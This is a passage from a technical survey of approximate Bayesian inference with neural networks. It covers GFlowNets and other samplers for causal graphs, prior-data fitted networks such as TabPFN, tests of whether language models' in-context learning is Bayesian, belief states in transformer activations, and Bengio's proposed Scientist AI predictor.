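With two variables there are three possible graphs. Suppose the empty graph scores 1, A → B scores 3 and B → A scores 2. Their posterior probabilities are then 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Starting from the empty graph, a perfectly trained network would stop with probability 1/6, add A → B with probability 1/2 and add B → A with probability 1/3. After adding either arrow it must stop, because the reverse arrow would close a cycle. For A → B, detailed balance holds because 1 × 1/2 × 1 = 3 × 1 × 1/6.

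During training, the computer squares the logarithm of the ratio between the two sides and adjusts the network to make the result smaller. R enters this calculation only as the ratio R(G′)/R(G), which is quick to compute because it depends only on the variable that gains a parent.

For larger graphs, the trained network satisfies the equation only approximately. Deleu and colleagues saw more variable results with 50 variables than with 20, partly because the network fitted the equation less well. Large data sets also make training harder, because a single arrow can then change the score by an enormous factor. Shrinking the logarithms of the scores would make training easier, but the samples would then follow a flattened posterior, as with a temperature above 1 in weight-space methods.

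### Sampling the effects along with the graph

The likelihood P(D | G) has an exact formula only for a few kinds of model. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, therefore extended the method to sample the parameters θ, which describe how each variable depends on its parents. Their program, JSP-GFN, first builds the graph as before. When it stops adding arrows, the network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the parameters, and the program draws θ from it. The score becomes

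R(G, θ) = P(D | θ, G) × P(θ | G) × P(G)

and the balance equation becomes

R(G, θ) × P(G′ | G) × P(θ′ | G′) = R(G′, θ′) × P_B(G | G′) × P(θ | G)

The probability of drawing the parameters, which includes the decision to stop, replaces P(stop | G). This score requires no averaging over θ, so each effect can be a small neural network. Training can also use small batches instead of the whole data set.

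JSP-GFN approximates the distribution over each graph's parameters with a Gaussian, as weight-space methods often do. The Gaussian has a single peak and, in most experiments, no correlations between parameters. JSP-GFN can therefore represent many graphs, but only one region of parameter values for each graph.

### DiBS: graphs as moving particles

Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *DiBS*, replace the search through separate graphs with movement through a continuous space. They give each variable i two lists of numbers, uᵢ and vᵢ, and set the probability of an arrow from i to j to

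1 / (1 + exp(−α uᵢ·vⱼ))

where uᵢ·vⱼ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A complete set of these lists is a "particle". The method starts with perhaps 30 random particles and uses the gradient of the log posterior to move them towards graphs that fit well. Another term pushes particles apart when they come close to each other, so that they don't all end up at the same graph. A penalty discourages cycles. As training proceeds, the method raises α, which drives every arrow's probability towards zero or one, until each particle stands for a single graph.

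This takes seconds or minutes on a graphics processor. With only one particle, the procedure reduces to a search for one best graph, so it can represent uncertainty only by using several. The user has to choose the number of particles in advance and cannot draw more samples later. The penalty also does not strictly rule out cycles, and in a test by Deleu and colleagues, 1.5% of the graphs from DiBS contained one.

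### AVICI: edge probabilities from simulated training data

AVICI, which Lorch and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses amortised inference. A simulator draws a random graph and generates a data set from it, which is fed to a neural network. The network outputs a probability for every possible arrow, and training rewards it for giving high probability to the arrows in the simulated graph. After training on many thousands of such examples, the network, which has only 4.2 million weights, can process a new data set in a few seconds on an ordinary processor. Users need a realistic simulator but no formula for the likelihood, which is an advantage in fields such as genetics.

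AVICI treats the arrows as independent, much as a factorised Gaussian treats weights. This loses the dependence between arrows, as the three equally probable graphs on A, B and C show. The correct edge probabilities are 1/3 for A → B, 2/3 for B → A, 2/3 for B → C and 1/3 for C → B. Drawing each arrow independently with these probabilities gives one of the three correct graphs only about 30% of the time. The other samples have cycles, missing arrows or the excluded form A → B ← C. Two of the three AVICI networks were trained with a penalty on cycles, but a penalty that worked perfectly would prevent the network from giving both A → B and B → A a positive probability, which the correct answer requires here.

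*SVI-DAG* (Zinage, 2026) criticises recent Bayesian methods for ignoring dependencies between edges, and models these dependencies with a more flexible distribution. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) keeps independent edges and argues that a shared network captures the dependencies, because it computes every edge probability from the whole data set. Using the whole data set makes each probability more accurate, but the edges are still independent given the data set, so the problem with the three genes remains.

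The individual edge probabilities can be good. Lorch and colleagues tested AVICI on simulated systems of 30 variables whose graphs, effects and noise differed from those in training. In the table, F1 combines the share of predicted edges that were right with the share of true edges that were found, counting an edge as predicted if its probability exceeded 50%.

| Simulated data, including interventions | Calibration error, AVICI | Calibration error, DiBS | F1, AVICI | F1, best other method |
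|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects | 0.011 | 0.056 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Non-linear effects | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Gene activity | 0.024 | 0.093 | 0.34 | 0.09 |

Most possible arrows are absent from a sparse graph, and their absence is easy to predict, which helps keep all the calibration errors small. On gene data without interventions, AVICI's F1 score fell to zero, but its calibration error was only 0.018. Its predictions had become vague, which is much safer than being confidently wrong. Lorch and colleagues caution that the method has no theoretical guarantee of performance.

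### Comparisons with exact posteriors

The clearest test of these methods is on five variables. Deleu and colleagues scored all 29,281 graphs for each of 20 simulated data sets of 100 observations and compared the exact posterior with samples from DAG-GFlowNet. The probabilities of individual arrows and of longer paths agreed closely. The 2023 study repeated the comparison for methods that also infer the parameters:

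| Method | Typical error in an edge probability | Correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 0.215 | 0.819 |
| VBG (GFlowNet for the graph, variational for the parameters) | 0.237 | 0.816 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.737 |
| Markov chain over graphs and parameters | 0.357 | 0.067 |

An error of 0.018 is impressive, since an error of 0.3 would make an edge probability almost useless. The last row is not evidence against Markov chains in general, because a correlation near zero on such a small problem suggests that this chain had not converged. Changing the graph and its parameters together is especially hard for a chain, because the number of parameters changes with the graph.

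The model in this test also used the true noise level, which was the same for every variable. Under that assumption, observations can make one graph more probable than others in its equivalence class, which is often not possible with real data.

### Proteins and genes

The standard real data set comes from Sachs and colleagues, who measured 11 signalling proteins in human immune cells in 2005. Researchers usually compare their results with a 17-arrow reference network that reflects expert opinion. Deleu and colleagues used 853 measurements made without targeted interventions. "Changes" is the average number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the reference. AUROC is the chance that a random arrow in the reference has a higher probability than a random arrow outside it.

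| Method | Arrows per graph | Changes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain on graphs | 11.0 | 22.7 | 0.508 |
| Gadget, a newer Markov chain method | 10.6 | 21.8 | 0.479 |
| DiBS | 12.6 | 23.3 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.3 | 22.9 | 0.541 |

All these results are poor. Guessing would achieve an AUROC of 0.5, and a graph with no arrows would need only 17 changes to match the reference. BCD Nets comes closest to the reference mainly because it predicts few arrows. The reference may be incomplete, and the proteins may affect one another in loops, which acyclic graphs cannot represent.

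Interventions help a great deal. With 5,400 measurements, many from cells in which a chemical had altered one of the proteins, the AUROC rose to 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for a Markov chain. An earlier exact calculation of the edge probabilities had reached 0.816, so even with just 11 variables, the GFlowNet achieved only about 60% of the exact posterior's improvement over guessing.

Deleu and colleagues applied JSP-GFN to 4,200 of the protein measurements and to the activity of 61 genes in 2,628 observations. They scored how well the samples predicted new data by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. On the proteins, where the new data came from interventions absent from training, JSP-GFN scored 26,790, worse than the 25,780 of the better of two Markov chains. On the genes, the larger problem, it did much better, scoring 265,100 against 1,073,000. However, no exact posterior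 is available for 61 genes, so the comparison cannot show whether JSP-GFN found all the plausible graphs.

### The largest problems so far

Recent research on GFlowNets has mostly used small graphs, often because exact answers are available for them. *Evaluating GFlowNet from partial episodes for stable and flexible policy-based training* (2026) compares training methods on five variables. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) uses ten simulated variables and the 11 proteins. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) also trains a GFlowNet on the protein data, then refines its samples by asking an expert about particular arrows.

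Markov chains have been used on much larger networks. Nikzad and colleagues ran one on data simulated from networks of 37 to 441 variables. On the largest network, an ordinary chain rejects more than 99.9% of the changes it proposes. Their program calculates how long the chain would stay in its current state and skips those steps, which made it about 200 times faster and made runs of trillions of steps practical. The speed makes a chain more likely to reach every plausible group of graphs, but does not guarantee that it will.

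The largest recent application to real data appears to be by Han, Vo and Brown (2025), in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data*, who analysed 521 genes, with about 271,000 possible arrows. They used experiments that had perturbed each gene separately. From these they estimated T, a table of each gene's total effect on every other, including effects that pass through third genes. If all effects are linear, T is related to the table B of direct effects by

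T = (I − B)⁻¹, and therefore B = I − T⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Exact knowledge of T would determine every arrow, so the experiments remove the ambiguity within equivalence classes and leave only measurement noise. The entries of B are also ordinary numbers, which allows a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample them without stepping from graph to graph. Han and colleagues report that the edge probabilities held up across subsets of the data and in a second set of experiments. This shows consistency, though the true gene network is unknown.

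The largest Bayesian analyses of causal graphs do not use a network trained to generate hypotheses. Such a network may still scale better, but current results do not show that it does.

### Missing modes, spurious modes and inaccurate probabilities

Bengio divides the errors of an approximate posterior into three kinds. A missing mode is a plausible hypothesis that the approximation gives almost no probability. A spurious mode is an implausible hypothesis that it gives too much probability. In the third kind of error, the approximation includes the right hypotheses but gets their probabilities somewhat wrong.

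All three occurred on the protein data. A thousand samples from BCD Nets contained only two different graphs, although many others fitted the data well. DiBS produced some graphs with log scores almost 1,900 below that of the best known graph, which makes them practically impossible. When JSP-GFN used all 4,200 measurements, it concentrated on a few graphs, and the probabilities it gave them did not match their scores.

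Inaccurate probabilities and spurious modes are comparatively easy to correct because the network generates the affected graphs, so the computer can score them and training can adjust their probabilities. Bengio also considers spurious modes less dangerous when the question is whether an action could cause harm, because a false theory that predicts harm only leads to too much caution.

The two-variable example shows why a network's own samples do not reveal a missing mode. The scores were 1 for the empty graph, 3 for A → B and 2 for B → A. Suppose the network stops at the empty graph with probability 1/4, adds A → B with probability 3/4, and adds B → A only once in a million times. The detailed balance equation for A → B still holds, since 1 × 3/4 × 1 = 3 × 1 × 1/4, and the two graphs that appear in the samples have the right ratio, 3 to 1. Yet the network almost never samples B → A, which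 has a posterior probability of one third.

This limits a common test used when there are too many graphs to enumerate. Researchers plot the logarithm of each sampled graph's probability against the logarithm of its score and look for a straight line with a slope of 1. The faulty network would pass because only the height of its line would be wrong, and the correct height depends on P(D), which is unknown. When Deleu and colleagues found a slope close to 1 with 20 variables, they limited their claim accordingly, calling the approximation accurate "at least around the modes it captures".

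The equation for B → A, however, is far from holding. Its left side is 0.000001 and its right side is 0.5, so the squared logarithm of their ratio is about 172. If training uses only the network's own choices, this error comes up about once in a million choices and adds about 0.0002 to the average loss. If a tenth of the choices are instead random, with both arrows equally likely, the program tries B → A about 5% of the time. The error then adds about 8.6 to the average loss, which is enough for training to correct it.

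DAG-GFlowNet explores by mixing random moves with the network's own. It stores these moves and trains on batches drawn from the store. This is valid because the detailed balance equation has to hold for every pair of graphs, so the training pairs can come from any source that eventually covers them all. Such exploration is harder with the usual variational objective, which is an average over the approximation's own samples.

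Random moves work well for finding plausible graphs similar to those the network already generates. They are much less likely to find one that differs in many arrows, especially if all the graphs in between score badly. Adding arrows at random would produce a particular ten-arrow graph on ten variables only about once in a trillion attempts. Bengio therefore proposes a separate, more exploratory generator of hypotheses, and suggests making sure the system also considers theories people have already written down. Once someone has named a candidate, it is easy to test, because a computer can calculate its score and estimate how often the network would generate it.

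AVICI's training has a different safeguard. The simulator samples each graph from the prior before generating the data, so graphs appear in training at the rate set by the prior, even if the network would give them little probability. If the network gives almost no probability to an arrow in the true graph, the loss is large. This safeguard covers only the kinds of graph and data that the simulator produces.

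## Networks that average over hypotheses in a single pass

AVICI learns from simulated data sets to estimate the probability of each arrow in a causal graph. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) also learns from simulated data sets, but it outputs a prediction instead of arrow probabilities. Given a whole data set and a new input, it approximates the posterior predictive distribution in one pass, which averages over hypotheses without outputting any individual hypothesis.

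### Training on simulated data sets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the method. The user supplies a program that can draw a random hypothesis from the prior and simulate data from it. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program draws a hypothesis, for example a random curve with some noise around it.
2. It simulates a data set from this hypothesis and hides some of the outcomes.
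3. The network receives the visible examples D and an input x whose outcome y is hidden. It outputs a probability q(y | x, D) for each possible outcome.
4. The computer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the log loss, −log q(y | x, D).

After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes a real data set as input, just as it took the simulated ones. Researchers call this in-context learning, and large language models do something similar when a prompt contains worked examples. The network is a transformer, a design in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. Müller and colleagues left out the usual position markers, so the order of the examples cannot affect the prediction.

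### Why the log loss leads to the posterior predictive

Suppose a simulator picks one of two coins with equal probability. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. The simulator flips the chosen coin twice, shows the network the first result and hides the second. Of a million simulated data sets, about 500,000 begin with heads, 400,000 of them from coin A and 100,000 from coin B. The second flip is also heads in about 80% of these coin A cases and 20% of these coin B cases, for a total of about 340,000.

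The training data don't include which coin the simulator picked, so after a first head the network minimizes its average log loss by giving the next flip a probability of heads of 340,000/500,000 = 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same number. The posterior probability of coin A is 0.8, so the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The general argument is just as short. Let p(y | x, D) be the frequency of outcome y among all simulated cases with the same x and D. By the rules of probability, this is the posterior predictive under the simulator's prior. The average loss is then

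average of −log q(y | x, D) = average entropy of p + average KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy of p does not depend on the network, and the KL divergence is smallest when q equals p, so the posterior predictive gives the lowest possible loss. However, a particular network may be unable to represent p, or training may not find it.

The KL divergence here is in the opposite direction from the one in variational inference, so the loss is high when the network gives too little probability to a plausible outcome. If the posterior predictive gives an outcome a probability of 0.3 and the network gives it 0.001, the average loss rises by about 2.1 bits. But this penalty only helps with hypotheses that the simulator produces often enough. With Bengio's suggested prior of 2^(−L), a 40-bit theory would turn up about once in a trillion data sets. A network could handle such a theory only by generalising from other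 theories.

Müller and colleagues tested their networks on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over curves whose posterior predictive has an exact formula. The network's averages and confidence ranges were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. When the smoothness and scale of the curves were also unknown, there was no exact formula, but the network came closer to the best possible loss than two standard methods. It was over 200 times faster than one and at least 1,000 times faster than the other, a Markov chain sampler. Müller and colleagues also trained PFNs to imitate the averaged predictions of small Bayesian neural networks, so the hypotheses in the simulator can be settings of a network's weights.

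### TabPFN

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, applied the method to tables, such as hospital records with one row per patient. The hypotheses of their network, TabPFN, are structural causal models. These are causal graphs in which each variable is a function of its parents plus random noise. For each training data set, the simulator

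1. draws a directed acyclic graph;
2. gives each arrow a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree;
3. sends random noise through the graph to generate the rows;
4. picks some variables as the visible columns and another as the outcome to predict;
5. adds common defects of real tables, such as missing values.

Training TabPFN on about 100 million such data sets took two weeks on eight consumer graphics processors. Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 57 real data sets with up to 10,000 rows, splitting each one ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. The best competing method was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. In the table, 1 is the best score any method achieved on a data set and 0 is the worst.

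| | TabPFN | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, default settings | 0.939 | 0.752 |
| Classification, tuned | 0.952 | 0.822 |
| Predicting numbers, default settings | 0.923 | 0.872 |
| Predicting numbers, tuned | 0.968 | 0.875 |

The rescaling hides how large the raw differences were. The scores measure how well a method ranks cases or predicts numbers, not how well it expresses uncertainty.

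Later versions are much larger. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes a network of 220 million weights that accepts up to a million rows. One version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets that, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), its designers selected from 1,053. The basic model also ranks first on ScoringBench, which is more relevant here because it scores the whole predicted distribution of a numerical outcome. In medicine, however, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports a tie between such networks and established methods.

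### Predicting the effects of interventions

TabPFN averages over causal graphs, but it predicts what one would observe, which can differ from what would happen after an intervention. Suppose that half the patients in a study chose to take a drug, and that 80% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the others. For another patient who chose the drug, TabPFN should predict recovery with a probability of about 80%. If the drug causes the difference, then 80% would also recover if everyone were given it. But if the drug does nothing, and patients with mild illness were both more likely to take it and more likely to recover, then giving it to everyone would leave the overall recovery rate at 60%.

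Robertson and colleagues designed *Do-PFN* (2025) to predict the result of an intervention. Its simulator draws a structural causal model, generates observations from it, and then intervenes on the same model by setting one variable from outside. The network receives only the observations and must predict the result. By the same argument about the log loss, the best prediction averages the predictions of the possible causal models, weighting each by its probability given the observations.

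If the simulator produces the two explanations of the drug data equally often, and both fit the data equally well, the best answer is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70. Data on more patients would not change this answer. Because the data don't favor either explanation, the answer depends on how often the simulator produces each one. If it produced the first nine times as often as the second, the answer would be 0.78.

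CausalPFN, which Balazadeh and colleagues introduced in the same year, uses a narrower simulator. According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), it learns from data sets without confounding, in which treatment and outcome have no unmeasured common cause. That assumption rules out the second explanation in the drug example unless the table records how ill the patients were, so CausalPFN should output about 80%.

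### Data from outside the simulated prior

The argument about the log loss applies to data sets that the simulator could have produced. With other data, the exact posterior predictive may itself be confidently wrong, because no hypothesis in the prior is true. A PFN trained only on straight lines would at best reproduce the false certainty of the lines fitted to y = x² earlier. The network may also compute the posterior predictive badly, because it was never trained on such data.

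*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) tested the causal networks in different situations. In the "back-door" setting, the data include the common causes of treatment and outcome that one needs to adjust for. In the "front-door" setting, a common cause is hidden, but the data include an intermediate variable through which the treatment has its whole effect. Lower errors are better:

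| Method | Back-door | Front-door |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| TabPFN-3.5 with a standard adjustment (DR-learner) | 0.14 | not listed |
| Neural network with the front-door formula | not listed | 0.23 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled when the data violated its assumption. Do-PFN, whose simulator covers more kinds of causal model, did about equally well in both settings, but it was clearly worse than CausalPFN when there was no hidden cause. Its wider prior seems to explain this gap, although the two networks also differ in other ways. In the front-door setting, their margins of error overlap. The best method in each setting used a formula suited to that setting, so choosing it requires knowing which setting applies.

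Ordinary prediction has a similar problem. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that the TabArena tasks assume training and test rows come from the same distribution. Another benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests on later dates or on new groups, such as a hospital absent from the training rows. Earlier networks of this type did worse than well-tuned conventional methods on these tests. Prior Labs therefore changed the simulator to include data sets whose test rows come from a different group than the training rows. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best conventional methods on these tests. When larger tables were included, tuned ensembles of ordinary neural networks still did better.

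The new version also has a wider network and a different encoding of the data, so the change to the simulator may explain only part of the improvement. The rankings also don't measure whether the network becomes less confident when a new group differs from the old ones. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN's uncertainty is closely tied to the designed prior. If the simulator never changes the relationship between inputs and outcomes from one group to the next, the network isn't trained to allow for such a change.

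### Recovering the epistemic part

A PFN returns a single predictive distribution, which does not show how much of the uncertainty is epistemic. To find out, one can ask how the prediction would change after further observations. For a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal prior probability, the exact answers are:

| | After 1 head and 1 tail | After 50 heads and 50 tails |
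|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next flip | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The same probability after one more head | 0.600 | 0.505 |
| Standard deviation of the long-run share of heads | 0.22 | 0.05 |

A martingale posterior uses this idea with the network's own predictions:

1. Draw the next observation at random from the predicted distribution.
2. Add it to the data set as though it were real, and repeat many times.
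3. Calculate the quantity of interest, such as the share of heads, from the extended data set.
4. Return to the original data and do the same again. The spread of the results over many runs is the epistemic uncertainty about that quantity.

The name comes from the martingale property, which requires that imagined data leave the prediction unchanged on average. After one head and one tail, an imagined head raises the probability of heads to 0.6 and an imagined tail lowers it to 0.4. Each is equally likely, so the average is still 0.5.

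Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, developed an efficient sampling procedure of this kind and proved that it converges. Ng, Fong and colleagues (2025), in *TabMGP*, used TabPFN to generate the imagined rows. They report that their uncertainty ranges had nearly correct coverage, meaning the ranges contained the true value about as often as they should. Their method often did better than standard Bayesian models and than martingale posteriors with hand-designed prediction rules.

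The result depends on the kind of data imagined. In the drug example, imagining more observational rows would eventually fix the two recovery rates near 80% and 40%, but an ideal Do-PFN would still predict 70% for the intervention at the end of every run. Because the runs would agree almost perfectly, the uncertainty about the drug's effect would seem to have disappeared. The imagined data would have to include experiments to reveal it. This is another case of Young's third category, uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce.

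### Is in-context learning in language models Bayesian?

A language model is also trained to minimise a log loss, but on real documents instead of simulated data sets. Many researchers have therefore proposed that its in-context learning is approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this using the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They gave models a series of coin flips, random numbers or short patient records, let them continue it, and compared the results with a standard Bayesian model's continuations. The models included Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now several generations old.

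After 50 coin flips, most models, with the main exception of GPT-4, stayed within the expected range when they generated another 25. Departures were more common when they generated another 100. In the test with random numbers, every model that Falck and colleagues tried except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the reference. The spread of the continuations should also shrink at a known rate as a model sees more flips. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen only a few flips.

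Falck and colleagues expected some drift over long series because small errors add up. A 1% chance of an error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. They therefore kept the series short and looked only for large departures.

These results show that the tested models don't treat examples in a prompt as independent draws from one unknown distribution, but the models could still be doing another form of Bayesian inference. The order of items matters in ordinary text, and a series of numbers may have a trend. A perfect posterior predictive for text would allow for this, so it could fail the test even though every prediction followed Bayes' rule. Either way, a martingale posterior computed from such a model would mix drift with genuine uncertainty. PFNs have an advantage here because their simulators can generate rows whose order carries no information.

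### Belief states in a network's activations

So far the evidence concerns outputs. Some researchers have looked for the distributions inside the network, in its activations, the numbers that its units compute for a given input. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict symbols from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An ideal predictor keeps a "belief state", a probability for each hidden state, and updates it after every symbol x:

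new belief in state j ∝ Σ (old belief in state i) × P(emit x and move to j | i), with the sum running over all i

When a process has three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about which state the process is in. For one such process, the possible belief states form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations at the end of the network for every input sequence and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the correct belief state. The regression's output reproduced the fractal. The fit improved as the network trained, and the regression also worked on sequences left out of the fitting. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the fractal disappeared.

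A second process generates two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Many of its 36 belief states imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Distances between the network's activations, with all layers combined, closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore keeps information that is useful only for predicting symbols after the next one.

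A successful readout shows that a linear formula can extract the information, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested how the network updates its beliefs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested whether the three-state network uses the directions that the regression had found, by changing the activations along them. If it did, its predictions should have changed to match the new belief state, but they barely changed.

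The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. When the directions in the activations are uncorrelated, the weight on each one is

covariance with the target / (variance of the direction + penalty)

Ordinary regression has no penalty, so a direction with a variance of 0.00000001 and a covariance of 0.000001 gets a weight of 100, while one with a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.1. With a penalty of 0.001, the first weight falls to 0.001 and the second hardly changes. In the three-state network, one direction with almost no variance received over 90% of the total squared weight.

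| Readout | Error in reading the belief state | Error in the output after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directions chosen for their effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression also read the belief states better on new sequences, so testing on them did not expose the problem. The penalised readout was less exact but mostly changed the output as a real change of belief would. This effect on the output is much better evidence that the network uses a belief state, at least in this tiny example. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a similar standard that also requires a readout to predict how the state changes over time. The paper also compares trained networks with untrained ones.

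The evidence is less direct in larger models. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long series of random numbers. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions approached the true distribution, and its activations reflected the distribution's mean and standard deviation. The geometry of these activations seemed too complex for a simple linear account. Finding that the model encodes an estimated mean does not show whether it also represents how uncertain that estimate is.

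### Checks against exact posteriors

The belief states of Shai and colleagues represent uncertainty about the current state of a process that stays the same throughout training, not about which process is at work. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) includes tasks in which the hypotheses are about the process itself. In one, each sequence follows a new random rule that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such rules, far too many to memorise. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain, so the correct prediction for a new input gives each a probability of 1/15, with an entropy of 3.91 bits.

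A transformer with 2.7 million weights matched the correct entropy to within 0.003 bits on average. Two distributions can have the same entropy and still differ, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities themselves. On new inputs, about 2.7% of the probability was in the wrong place. A simpler network of the same size, without attention, missed the correct entropy by 1.85 bits. Both networks had the same training objective, so the argument about the log loss does not by itself explain the transformer's accuracy.

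They also tested hidden Markov models, giving the network the rules of each new process at the start. The average error was 0.000075 bits on sequences with 20 predictions, the length used in training. On sequences with 50 predictions it was 0.029 bits, which is nearly 400 times larger but still small. Because the exact answer is known, this increase measures how much worse the approximation gets on sequences longer than those in training.

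### Uncertainty during delayed generalisation

Some networks fit their training examples early but start to answer new ones correctly only much later, an effect called grokking. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) studied grokking with in-context modular arithmetic. Each prompt contains examples of the rule z = (ax + by) mod p, where p is fixed. The values of a and b differ between tasks, and the network must infer them from the examples in the prompt.

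Qchohi and Rossi used IVON and last-layer Laplace to sample weights, and measured epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the weights and the answer. This uncertainty fell sharply around the time the network began to generalise. It stayed high with 32 different training tasks and was low with 256 or more. Measuring it doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a high value could serve as a warning that a network has only memorised its training data.

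This is a distribution over weights, so it does not show that the activations hold a distribution over a and b. The measure may even misclassify uncertainty about a and b. The arithmetic is deterministic, so if the examples are correct, all uncertainty about the answer is epistemic. But if a prompt leaves several values of a and b possible, every sampled network should spread its probability over several answers, and the usual formula counts this shared spread as aleatoric.

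The results fit this interpretation. The "aleatoric" part fell steadily as the prompts grew longer, which true randomness would not do. When Qchohi and Rossi replaced some of the example answers with random ones, both parts rose, although the final question was always free of noise. The rise in the aleatoric part, which they found slightly surprising, is expected if that part includes uncertainty about a and b, because wrong examples make the rule harder to infer.

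## Explanations in natural language and cautious bounds on harm

Causal graphs and tables describe a fixed list of variables. Many important questions have no such list, and much of the evidence on them is text that may be wrong. Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would handle these questions by assigning probabilities to statements in ordinary language. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design in detail.

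### Records of who claimed what

A language model trained to continue text learns what people write, including their errors. The Scientist AI would instead learn from records that a program prepares from the source texts. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven theorem. Everything else becomes a "communication act", which records that a person or organisation said something at a particular time and place. For example, one record might state that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth constantly accelerates upward. That record is true even though the claim is false. Whether the claim is true is treated as an unknown, called a latent statement, which the system has to assess.

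Suppose five websites claim that a compound damages the liver. Before anyone reads them, the claim has a probability of 0.1, and a website that looks into the matter would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. If all five investigated independently, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.964. If four of them copied the first, there is only one piece of evidence, and the probability is 0.250. Now give these two explanations of the websites equal prior probabilities. Copying makes the agreement less surprising, so its posterior probability rises to 0.855, and the average is

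0.855 × 0.250 + 0.145 × 0.964 ≈ 0.354

A system that had settled on independent investigation would be 96% sure of the claim.

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the program that prepares the records but do not provide an algorithm. Because Bayes' rule treats the data as certain, averaging over explanations cannot correct a false claim that the program has filed as a factual record. They therefore want the program to treat a source as a communication act unless it clearly qualifies as factual.

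### The Predictor and the Explainer

The central component, the Predictor, is a neural network with a single setting of its weights. It takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). For example, it might return 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. This example comes from *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to build the system.

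The Predictor can answer directly, in one pass, or with the help of a second component, the Explainer:

1. The Explainer proposes a few latent statements that bear on the question, such as "the other websites copied the first".
2. The Predictor gives each of them a probability, and the program draws "true" or "false" accordingly.
3. The Predictor answers the original question, taking these truth values as given.
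4. The program repeats the process and averages the answers.

When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to judge facts even in fields where the training data contain only claims.

The Explainer selects what to consider, but the Predictor sets all the probabilities. An omission therefore has a different effect from a missing mode in a GFlowNet, where a graph the network never generates gets no weight. If the Explainer omits copying, copying is not ruled out, and the Predictor's direct estimates have to account for it. If they don't, the answer could still be 0.96.

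With exact probabilities, the direct answer and the averaged one would be equal. Bengio and colleagues expect a network's direct answers to be less consistent, which is one reason for the Explainer. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether existing language models have this consistency.

### The prior and the training objective

The hypotheses behind these probabilities are causal models, written as programs. For any statement, each program specifies which other statements directly affect it and how. A program's prior probability falls exponentially with its length, as in the 2^(−L) prior that Bengio suggested earlier. With that prior, a model 100 bits longer than another becomes equally probable once it has predicted the data better by 100 bits in total. If it gains a tenth of a bit per observation, that takes about 1,000 observations.

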